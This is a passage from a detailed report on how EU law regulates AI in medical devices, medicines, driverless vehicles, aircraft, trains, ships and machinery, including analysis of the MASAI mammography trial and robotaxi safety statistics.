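- It is in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

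Under this rule, software that informs a diagnosis cannot be in class I, however minor the illness. A notified body must therefore assess an app that grades acne for a dermatologist, but may not need to assess one that estimates a user's fertile days to help her conceive. Before 2021, a directive let manufacturers certify much more software themselves. Transitional rules allow some of those products to stay on sale until the end of 2028, so a hospital can still buy diagnostic software that no notified body has assessed.

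The mammogram reader's class is debatable. A missed breast cancer can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. Under EU guidance on software, the class also depends on how urgent the patient's situation is and how much the decision relies on the software. Screening is not an emergency, and a radiologist still decides whether to call the woman back, so class IIb is a reasonable choice. The manufacturer must justify that choice to the notified body.

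The IVDR has classes A to D and no equivalent of Rule 11, so it classifies software by the same rules as other tests. Tests for cancer screening, diagnosis or staging are in class C, so a notified body must also assess the biopsy software.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, two groups of member-state representatives, set out the consequences for the AI Act in joint guidance published on 19 June 2025 (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The table follows MDCG (2025) and assumes that the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components.

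| Device | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I | No, unless it is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| IVDR class A | No, unless it is sterile |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes and uses itself | No, if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the device regulations |

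In-house software is a large gap in the high-risk rules. A hospital that builds its own mammogram reader for its own patients does not need a notified body, so the software is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The same software would be high-risk if a company sold it. The hospital must still meet conditions under device law, such as having a suitable quality management system and explaining why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It also can't pass the software on to a legally separate hospital. The MDCG has acknowledged that in-house AI carries risks and promised further guidance.

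### One mammogram reader under two laws

For software that reads mammograms, the largest task under the MDR is the clinical evaluation, which has three parts for software. The manufacturer shows that what the software measures is related to the disease, that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and that its results are useful for the intended patients. The first part is easy because radiologists have long known what tumours look like on a mammogram. The third is much harder because the usefulness of the results depends on the women, the scanners and the people reading the results.

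The AI Act builds on this evidence, as the table shows.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical evidence of safety, performance and benefit | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules on training, validation and test data, including checks for bias |
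| Risk | Harm to patients, users and others | Harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Traceability | Identification of the device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system did |
| Use | Design and instructions that reduce mistakes by users | Oversight by people who can understand and override the system |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks on the model and its training data |

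The AI Act has no equivalent of clinical benefit. A detector could be very accurate at finding tiny tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and so lead to needless operations. Its manufacturer could meet the Act's accuracy requirement but would have trouble with the clinical evaluation.

The manufacturer can choose to keep one technical file, with the AI material added, and one quality management system. MDCG counts at least thirteen aspects that the AI Act requires in a quality system. Device makers already know several of these, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance. A company with an MDR certificate mainly needs new procedures for data governance, logging, transparency and human oversight. Merging the paperwork does not reduce what the company has to prove under either law.

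Some words have different meanings in the two laws, which can cause mistakes in a combined file. In the AI Act, "validation data" are for tuning a model, and "testing data" are for checking it independently afterwards. Device makers use "validation" to mean proof that a finished product works. If the company writes only that it "validated" the detector on 10,000 mammograms, the assessor needs to find out whether the company had already used those images to tune the model.

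The two laws also address different people. In device law, a "user" is the radiologist, or a patient who uses a device at home. The AI Act's "deployer" is usually the hospital, and a patient who uses an app privately is not a deployer. The instructions therefore have to serve both the person using the device and the institution responsible for oversight.

Human oversight also needs adapting to medicine. Stopping a highly autonomous surgical robot halfway through a cut could injure the patient, even though a stop button is a sensible safeguard for many machines. MDCG advises against designs that allow people to intervene at such critical moments. The manufacturer has to work out in its risk analysis when the surgeon can safely take over.

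A notified body can issue a certificate without examining every technical file. For class IIa and IIb devices, device law lets it examine a representative sample of a manufacturer's products, and MDCG says the same sampling applies to the AI requirements. A company whose only product is the mammogram reader can expect a full examination. If a company sells ten similar imaging products, a hospital should ask whether the notified body examined the file of the one it is buying.

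In the joint guidance, MDCG also says that AI that continues to learn after sale needs no new approval under either law for changes that the manufacturer planned and the notified body accepted at the initial assessment. This would remove the delay of up to 140 days described earlier for changes to certified devices. The guidance does not clearly cover a detector that does not learn in use but receives a retrained model every three months, so its manufacturer should get the notified body's agreement in writing.

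### What the 2026 amendments changed

The joint guidance is not binding and predates the Omnibus by a year. The classification table, the single technical file and the single quality system still apply, but several of the guidance's other answers are out of date.

| Subject | Joint guidance of June 2025 | Position since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules for devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
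| Units sold after that date | Must comply, because each unit counts separately | Exempt if the same type and model was already on sale and its design has not changed |
| Testing in real conditions | Article 60 of the AI Act covers only Annex III systems; device law governs clinical studies | Article 60 also covers devices, and device law still governs clinical studies |
| Quality management | Notified bodies consider selected provisions of Annex VII | They must also assess the Article 17 system and keep it under surveillance |
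| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Article 10(5), for providers | Article 4a, for providers and deployers |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | Binding template due by February 2026 | Voluntary template due by 2 September 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level as far as they can | They must support its development but need not guarantee a level |

The change for later units matters most commercially, because a manufacturer relying on the old guidance would prepare to make every unit it sells after the start date comply. The European Parliament and Council wrote one part of the guidance into law, so a medical device that is also listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage software, follows the device procedure.

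After the political deal on the Omnibus in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* called the high-risk status of these devices settled. That may change, because the Commission proposed a reform of both device regulations in December 2025 that would also move devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

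On the same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members have a financial interest in keeping these checks. Many in the industry want the opposite, and experts at a conference in Barcelona in November called for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so a company planning a launch in 2028 should work with the current rules.

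### What the MASAI trial found

A class IIb device can get its certificate without a randomised trial, and much of the evidence for imaging software comes from archived scans. Breast screening is an exception. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

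Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the software estimated the risk of cancer in each examination and marked suspicious areas on the images. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good test of a screening method because it includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The number of cancers found at screening was calculated from the published rates.

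| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses of the trial had found 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

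The researchers designed MASAI to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual method. They decided in advance that the interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes too far in reporting the 12% as an established reduction. The same caution applies to aggressive cancers. The AI group had fewer large or advanced interval tumours, 38 against 48, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

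The higher sensitivity has better statistical support, but it is hard to interpret. Radiologists working with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the other 65 or so might have stayed hidden for more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would eventually have caused harm, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer would not have. Longer follow-up, including deaths from breast cancer, would help to distinguish the two.

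The 80.5% from MASAI is not directly comparable with a manufacturer's own figure. MASAI measured radiologists and software working together, and it counted every interval cancer as a miss. A worse product can easily score higher when tested on archived images of known cancers.

### What MASAI means for the promised screening centres

MASAI supports the basic idea behind the Commission's network of AI-powered screening centres. A well-organised programme can use AI to save radiologists a great deal of time without a large loss of safety. The result is less useful for the underserved regions that the Commission also wants to reach. Most of the time saved came from dropping the second reading, so a programme with only one reader per mammogram has much less to gain. Every woman in the trial also had access to a scanner and at least one radiologist. The trial provides no evidence about screening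 for cardiovascular disease, the network's other purpose.

The trial also can't show that other products work. The researchers used only one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). They used one make of mammography machine, worked with fairly experienced radiologists and did not record the women's ethnicity. A competing product with the same class and the same kind of certificate may perform worse. Even for Transpara, the results may differ in a population with denser breasts, older machines or longer gaps between screenings. The trial did not settle whether radiologists lose skill when they rely on AI for years.

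Another problem is that any trial that waits two years for interval cancers will report on software that its maker has probably replaced. The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. The manufacturer can partly address this by running the old and new versions on the same archived images and showing that the new one finds at least as many cancers, but that comparison would not show how radiologists react to the new version.

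The screening centres are well placed to fill some of these gaps. If several ran two or three competing products on the same women's mammograms and followed the women for two years, hospitals could compare the products directly. Neither the MDR nor the AI Act requires a manufacturer to pay for such a comparison.

### How intended purpose draws the line

Software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Evidence of that intention includes the instructions and promotional material under both the MDR and the AI Act, as well as the clinical evaluation under the MDR and the technical documentation under the AI Act. A small change in purpose can have large legal effects, because most software that gains a medical purpose goes straight from being outside the device rules to class IIa under Rule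 11.

| Software | Without a medical purpose | With a medical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation recorder | Writes up what the doctor and patient said | Suggests a diagnosis from the conversation |
| Sleep app | Shows how long the user slept | Warns of possible sleep apnoea |
| Hospital bed planner | Predicts how many beds will be free | Predicts which patients will deteriorate |
| Chatbot | Answers questions on any subject | Assesses symptoms and advises whether to see a doctor |

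Products in the right-hand column would normally need assessment by a notified body and be high-risk under the AI Act. Only the Act's general duties apply to those in the middle column.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice help distinguish medical devices from other products. In *Brain Products* (2012), a company sold equipment that recorded brain activity and stated that it was not for medical use. The Court accepted that a product without a medical purpose is not a medical device, even if it measures the human body. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court held that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it never touches the patient, but that software that only stores or transmits data is not. If a product has both kinds of module, only the medical ones are devices. The maker of a consultation recorder can therefore certify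 its diagnostic module and keep its transcription module outside the device rules.

Authorities can challenge a device's classification, and competitors can do so in national courts. In 2024, Hamburg's higher regional court ruled against a company that sold a dermatology app as a class I device. The app sent dermatologists patients' photographs and answers, and the court found that it belonged at least in class IIa under Rule 11.

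A provider that wants to stay outside the medical device rules can apply a similar test to its own product. It should review everything it tells customers, including app-store descriptions, demonstrations and sales presentations, for any promise to assess an individual patient. It should then check whether the software's output makes sense without a medical purpose. A "wellness score" that rises with the probability of heart failure is hard to explain without one. Many manufacturers remain uncertain about what the AI Act covers and what the MDR covers, according to the International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices*.

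### Triage, insurance and paperwork

Annex III covers some health software that is not a medical device. Emergency triage software is the closest to the boundary with medical devices. Software that uses symptoms or vital signs to estimate how ill a patient is informs treatment, so it will usually be a device in class IIa or above. Software that dispatches ambulances based on incident type and distance may not be a device, but it is still high-risk under Annex III. Although a bad dispatching decision can be as deadly as a bad diagnosis, the provider can assess this software without a notified body.

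Annex III also lists AI used to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. If an insurer uses AI to calculate a customer's premium from age and medical history, that system counts as high-risk from 2 December 2027. The system profiles customers by evaluating their health, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply. The insurer must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

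The insurance entry does not expressly mention claims, so a private insurer's software that recommends refusing to pay for an operation may fall outside the list, even though it could harm a patient more than a higher premium would. The list covers more of public health insurance, because a separate entry includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential healthcare.

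Most administrative software is neither a medical device nor listed in Annex III. This includes tools that draft discharge letters, assign billing codes or order supplies, which can still harm patients. If a letter-writing tool changes "no allergy to penicillin" to "allergy to penicillin", the next doctor may avoid the best antibiotic, and the opposite mistake could be fatal. A hospital should test such tools on its own documents even though the AI Act does not require their providers to supply safety evidence.

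### General chatbots and medical questions

A general chatbot is the hardest case for a law based on intended purpose, because huge numbers of people may ask it about their symptoms even if its provider never markets it for medicine. If the provider consistently presents the chatbot as a general assistant and excludes medical uses, the chatbot will probably not be a medical device. A small company that sells a symptom checker built on the same model needs clinical evidence and an assessment by a notified body, even if both products give identical answers.

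A disclaimer does not always protect the provider. If its advertising shows a user uploading a photograph of a mole and learning whether it looks cancerous, the words "this is not medical advice" are unlikely to outweigh the advertising. The position is less clear when the provider says nothing about the assistant's purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the purpose of an assistant marketed for almost any task includes high-risk uses unless the provider limits them. In medicine, however, the assistant is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a device under the MDR, which requires a medical purpose. A provider that answers health questions in detail, keeps users' medical records and does not state the assistant's purpose would be taking a considerable legal risk.

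A general chatbot does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it for possible diagnoses. The doctor remains responsible for the decision and must also follow data protection law, which makes it risky to paste a patient's records into a public service. But if a hospital sets up the chatbot for a clinical task, for example by instructing it to recommend which patients need a scan, the hospital has given the software a medical purpose and may have made its own device. It would then need to meet the conditions for in-house devices or have the software certified.

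Patients have less protection when they consult a chatbot themselves. Someone who asks about chest pain at home is not a deployer under the AI Act, and no professional checks the answer. The chatbot's provider must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and the provider of the underlying model has duties under the chapter on general-purpose AI, but none of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for medical answers. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but predictable medical use does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk.

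### Developing and manufacturing medicines

The AI Act excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion normally covers software that proposes new drug molecules. Mistakes by such software are also less dangerous than a diagnostic tool's, because the drug still has to pass laboratory tests, clinical trials and the usual approval. AI used in a clinical trial needs more care. If it selects doses for participants, it directly affects their safety, and it may be a medical device as well as part of a trial that authorities must approve. In a 2024 paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines, the European Medicines Agency told companies to match their checks to the risk and to remain responsible for the results.

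In July 2025, the Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines, the first annex devoted to AI. For tasks that directly affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. A fixed image classifier that rejects cracked vials could qualify, but a large language model or a model that keeps learning on the production line could not. The manufacturer would have to test the classifier on independent data and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

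The consultation on Annex 22 closed on 7 October 2025, and regulators expected to finish the text in 2026. Manufacturers should check for a final version before they design a system around the draft's details, particularly its exclusion of generative AI, which could change. Until Annex 22 is in force, the existing rules on computerised systems apply to AI as they do to other software.

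## AI in road vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships

Transport law is in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to vehicles only once the Commission writes them into each sector's rules. By early December 2026, no binding transport rules appeared to include them. Some sectors do have detailed rules on automation, developed for reasons specific to those sectors.

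| Sector | Existing rules that cover AI | Rules based on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, lorries and buses | Type-approval rules for automated driving and driver assistance | None yet, and no deadline |
| Aircraft and air traffic | General certification and safety rules | Proposed in November 2025, not in force |
| Trains | Technical specifications for the EU rail system | Apparently none, and no deadline |
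| Ships | Marine equipment law, based on international standards | Apparently none, and no deadline |

### How a driverless taxi gets its approval

The main rules for road vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is two years older than the AI Act. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points, or park themselves (valet parking).

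A company that wants to run driverless taxis in a city centre first defines their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. These might be a particular set of streets, speeds of up to 50 km/h and no snow. A taxi must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and stop safely.

The company then prepares its safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the taxi is free of "unreasonable" risk. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the company's reasoning and hazard analyses, and spot-checks whether the engineers built what the documents describe. The company can keep its most confidential analyses on its own premises but must let the authority inspect them there.

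The authority also audits the company's safety management system, which covers how the company designs, tests, releases and monitors its software. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the company does not immediately fix any major failings the authority finds. Once the taxis are in service, the company must collect data on safety-relevant incidents and report them to the authorities and the Commission.

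Type-approval does not by itself allow the taxis to carry passengers. Member states still regulate traffic and local transport services, so a taxi with EU approval may need separate permission in each country where it operates.

### How safe a driverless taxi must be

The 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with human drivers. The taxi must not increase the overall risk to its passengers and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which equals 5 deaths per billion kilometres at an average city speed of 20 km/h.

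That figure is only indicative. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art, where such information is available. Average accident figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so an automated taxi that only matched the average could be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

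When the regulation was a draft, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, argued that authorities rather than manufacturers should set acceptable safety levels. The Commission kept the provision that lets manufacturers set them. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, now includes an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria. Manufacturers still choose the levels, but authorities can compare those choices with the guidance.

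### What test driving can prove

The company might try to prove by driving alone that it meets the target of 5 deaths per billion kilometres. If deaths occur at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *N* kilometres without one is e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*N*. To bring the bound down to 5 deaths per billion kilometres, the company would have to drive 600 million kilometres without a death.

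A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 12 hours a day at 20 km/h, would need about 68 years to cover the required 600 million kilometres. A single death would raise the requirement to about 950 million kilometres. Even taxis twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of completing 600 million kilometres without a death. The company would also update its software many times along the way, and after each major update the earlier kilometres might no longer count.

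Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has come closer to this distance than a European test fleet is likely to. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million kilometres) driven through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even with no deaths, that distance would only support an upper bound of about 7 deaths per billion kilometres, which is above the target.

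The analysis is much stronger for injuries because they are far more common than deaths. If human drivers would have had 500 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82% reduction would leave 90. Chance would typically shift that number by no more than about 20, which is far too little to explain the difference.

Waymo itself did the analysis comparing its driverless taxis with human drivers, and the result depends on a judgement about which drivers were "comparable", so it is hard to know whether the comparison is fair. It is also hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere, because it combines many software versions and comes from American roads. It is good evidence that driverless taxis can reduce injuries, but a European authority would still need to know how a particular version handles trams, narrow streets and local priority rules.

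### Scenario tests, simulation and audits

Regulators can't wait for vehicles to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres, so they test the situations most likely to cause harm. The 2022 regulation divides these situations into ordinary traffic, critical situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and failures of the vehicle itself.

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the taxi must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h or a visible cyclist who is crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist until the last moment, the taxi must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. When a crash would endanger someone's life whatever the taxi does, the software may not give people's lives different weight based on their personal characteristics.

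The regulation sets when the taxi must be able to avoid a crash with a vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the taxi is travelling 60 km/h faster than the other vehicle, the calculation allows 0.1 seconds to start braking, 0.15 seconds for the braking force to build up and 1.39 seconds for braking at 6 m/s². The taxi must therefore avoid the crash if the vehicle cuts in at least 1.64 seconds before the two would collide. A shuttle with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so its limit is 3.63 seconds.

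The authority chooses combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle position, and carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. It also introduces faults to see how the taxi responds. Some tests check for excessive caution, because a taxi that brakes hard for a manhole cover can cause a crash behind it.

A company can use simulation to repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, for example by varying the speed of a child who runs out from behind a van. The results can mislead if the simulated sensors work better in rain than the real ones. The European Commission therefore requires evidence that the simulation is credible, including comparisons with physical tests, and does not allow the company to rely on simulation alone for approval.

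The audit covers how the company will handle later versions and newly discovered dangers, which tests of the current software cannot cover. A good audit result does not show that the taxi drives well, so the authority also needs the physical tests.

### What the AI Act would add for cars

The vehicle rules already cover much of what the AI Act requires, as the table shows.

| AI Act requirement | Closest equivalent in the automated driving rules |
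|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety case and audited safety management system |
| Data quality | Records of the data used to validate simulations, and of how any continuously learning system processes data |
| Logging | Records of collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, with the software version |
| Instructions | Operating manual for owners, operators and authorities |
| Human oversight | On-board or remote operators, if the safety case relies on them |
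| Accuracy and robustness | Scenario tests and fault tests |
| Cybersecurity | UN Regulation No 155 on vehicle cybersecurity |

The clearest gap in the vehicle rules is that they have no general counterpart to the AI Act's checks for representative data and bias in the data used to train driving software. A company could therefore train its pedestrian detector mostly on images of adults without having to analyse how this affects its detection of children.

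Physical tests catch only some of these problems. For instance, the taxi must be able to detect wheelchair users, but the minimum collision tests specify only pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles, cars and other obstacles. The authority can ask for a test with a wheelchair, and would be wise to.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight are harder to carry over into vehicle law. An operator can tell a driverless taxi to stop or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it remotely. This suits a vehicle that must react in a fraction of a second, too quickly for an operator to intervene. If the Commission copied the oversight rules word for word, it could encourage companies to rely on a person who cannot prevent a crash.

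### The limit of 1,500 vehicles a year

Since 2022, a company has been able to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The limit comes from a scheme for small production runs, which exempts these vehicles from certain type-approval rules. Many vehicle rules assume a driver, so a taxi designed without a steering wheel cannot meet all of them.

In 2022, the Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. It did not take the first step until 2026, when it lifted the production limit only for cars with automated valet parking systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for these systems, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then allowed unlimited production of cars with these systems from 22 June 2026. Driverless taxis and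 shuttles remain subject to the limit.

In the parking tests, the authority places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for instance behind a bend or at the top of a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass with a larger dummy. The general rules call for special attention to children and prams in car parks, so an authority has good grounds to reject an object that is too large.

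The delegated regulation also allowed unlimited production of cars with driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. These systems follow UN Regulation No 171 and do not need a safety case under the 2022 regulation. They are likely to reach many more roads than driverless taxis in the next few years, and their safety depends heavily on drivers paying attention.

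### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets common vehicle rules, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches.

The UN approach is similar to the EU's. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor their vehicles after launch and use credible tests, which can include simulation, track tests and real-world driving, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The UN regulation covers a wider range of vehicles because it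 includes some light four-wheeled vehicles as well as cars, buses and lorries (categories listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Regulation No 185, the one that matters for type-approval, is still legally a draft despite the June vote. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027. That many objections would be surprising after the vote.

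Regulation No 185 will not automatically end the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles, because driverless vehicles also have to meet the rules on brakes, mirrors, seats and other parts. UN expert groups have been reviewing those rules one by one and had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations by June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once these amendments apply, fewer vehicles should need the exemptions that come with the limit. The Commission would still have to change EU law, as it did for valet parking after the UN updated its steering and braking rules.

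The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the UN regulations but called them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). That is sensible, because the regulations mainly set out how a manufacturer must argue that its vehicle is safe, and authorities have little experience of judging such arguments.

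### Aircraft

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's aviation regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. Collision-avoidance software in a large drone can therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1). Even though a failure of similar software in a passenger jet could kill hundreds of people, that software is not high-risk under the same provision.

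The AI Act still affects crewed aircraft because it amended the aviation regulation. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. This duty depends on the Act's definition of a safety component, not the list in Annex I, so it also applies to rules for passenger jets.

The original amendments covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles, which cover aircrew, air operations, airports and air traffic controllers and are reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council call this a technical correction and say the Commission must not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and certification procedures.

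Aviation is further along than the other transport sectors. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal uses a scale that EASA (2026) bases on the relationship between the AI and its users. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

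| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Removes noise from sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | Suggests airports for an emergency landing |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changes the route while the pilot watches and can override it |
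| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies a cargo aircraft without a pilot supervising it |

According to Unmanned Airspace, NPA 2025-07 covers only Level 1 and 2 AI that learns from data through supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) later. A pilot's assistant built on a large language model would therefore fall outside the first specifications, even if it only gave advice.

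Engineers normally prove that aircraft software is safe by breaking down what the aircraft must do into requirements for each part of the software, then testing each part against its requirements. Machine learning is a problem for this method because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers cannot trace each number inside it to a requirement. EASA therefore wants evidence about the data and the learning process, and tests of how the system performs on new data and under difficult conditions.

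EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If software changes an aircraft's route, the pilot needs enough time and information to notice and correct a mistake. The company has to show that the pilot can do this in abnormal situations, such as when the pilot is already dealing with an engine failure.

EASA proposes to base the checks on AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work on how much people rely on the results. A maintenance tool may not need formal qualification if engineers fully and independently verify everything it produces, but it needs qualification if they act on its output without such checks.

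None of this is binding yet. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. Its planning document lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic management, airports and drones, among others. In September 2026, EASA's summary of its recent work included a new concept paper from June but no second proposal. A company that wants approval for an AI system now should therefore agree early with EASA on the evidence required.

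### Trains and ships

Under the rail directive, (EU) 2016/797, companies need independent checks and an authorisation before they put trains and signalling into service. A camera system that detects obstacles for a driverless train could be high-risk as a safety component. The rail specifications do not yet include AI requirements, and the transport entry in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers road traffic but not railway signalling.

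For ships, Directive 2014/90/EU covers equipment that must be approved under international conventions, such as radar and fire detectors. AI that forms a safety component of such equipment can be high-risk. But an AI lookout system that alerts a ship's crew to small boats may fall outside the directive if no convention requires it. Marine equipment law would then not make it high-risk, even if the crew came to depend on it.

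### Testing under Article 60a

The new Article 60a of the AI Act lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I before those products go on sale. The article covers cars, trains, marine equipment and drones, but not passenger aircraft, because Annex I refers to aviation law only in a limited way.

A state that allows such tests must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before putting it into practice. The developer and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan. Unlike under Article 60, the authority's silence cannot count as approval.

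Article 60's time limits and consent rules apply here too. Qualified people must oversee the test, and authorities can inspect it without notice. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for damage.

Article 60a leaves out the requirement that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The omission makes sense for a moving car, because nobody can undo a turn into oncoming traffic, but it makes the other safeguards more important.

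Consent offers little protection when AI is tested on a public road. The AI Act defines the subjects of a test as people who participate in it, so a passenger in a test taxi must consent, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it probably isn't a subject. The pedestrian has to rely on the test plan, the supervisors and traffic law. A careful authority would therefore check how the developer limits the risk to people outside the vehicle, for example by starting at low speed with a safety driver.

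How Article 60a relates to sector law is also unclear. Tests must comply with the applicable vehicle, rail or other sector rules, but those rules "shall not affect the application" of Article 60a to the extent needed to make the test possible. A developer might read this as permission to ignore a vehicle rule that would prevent its test. It would be safer for the authority to state in the test plan which rules, if any, it has set aside.

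Developers of Section B products cannot yet use the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. Under the amended Article 2(2), the sandbox rules apply to these products only as far as their sector's law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The Commission has not written the rules needed to do this for driverless taxis, so for now Article 60a and national test permits are the main routes to public roads before type-approval.

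## AI in factory machines and robots

Machinery joined vehicles and aircraft in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I in July 2026. Unlike vehicle law, machinery law already has general rules for machines that learn, set out in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. This regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

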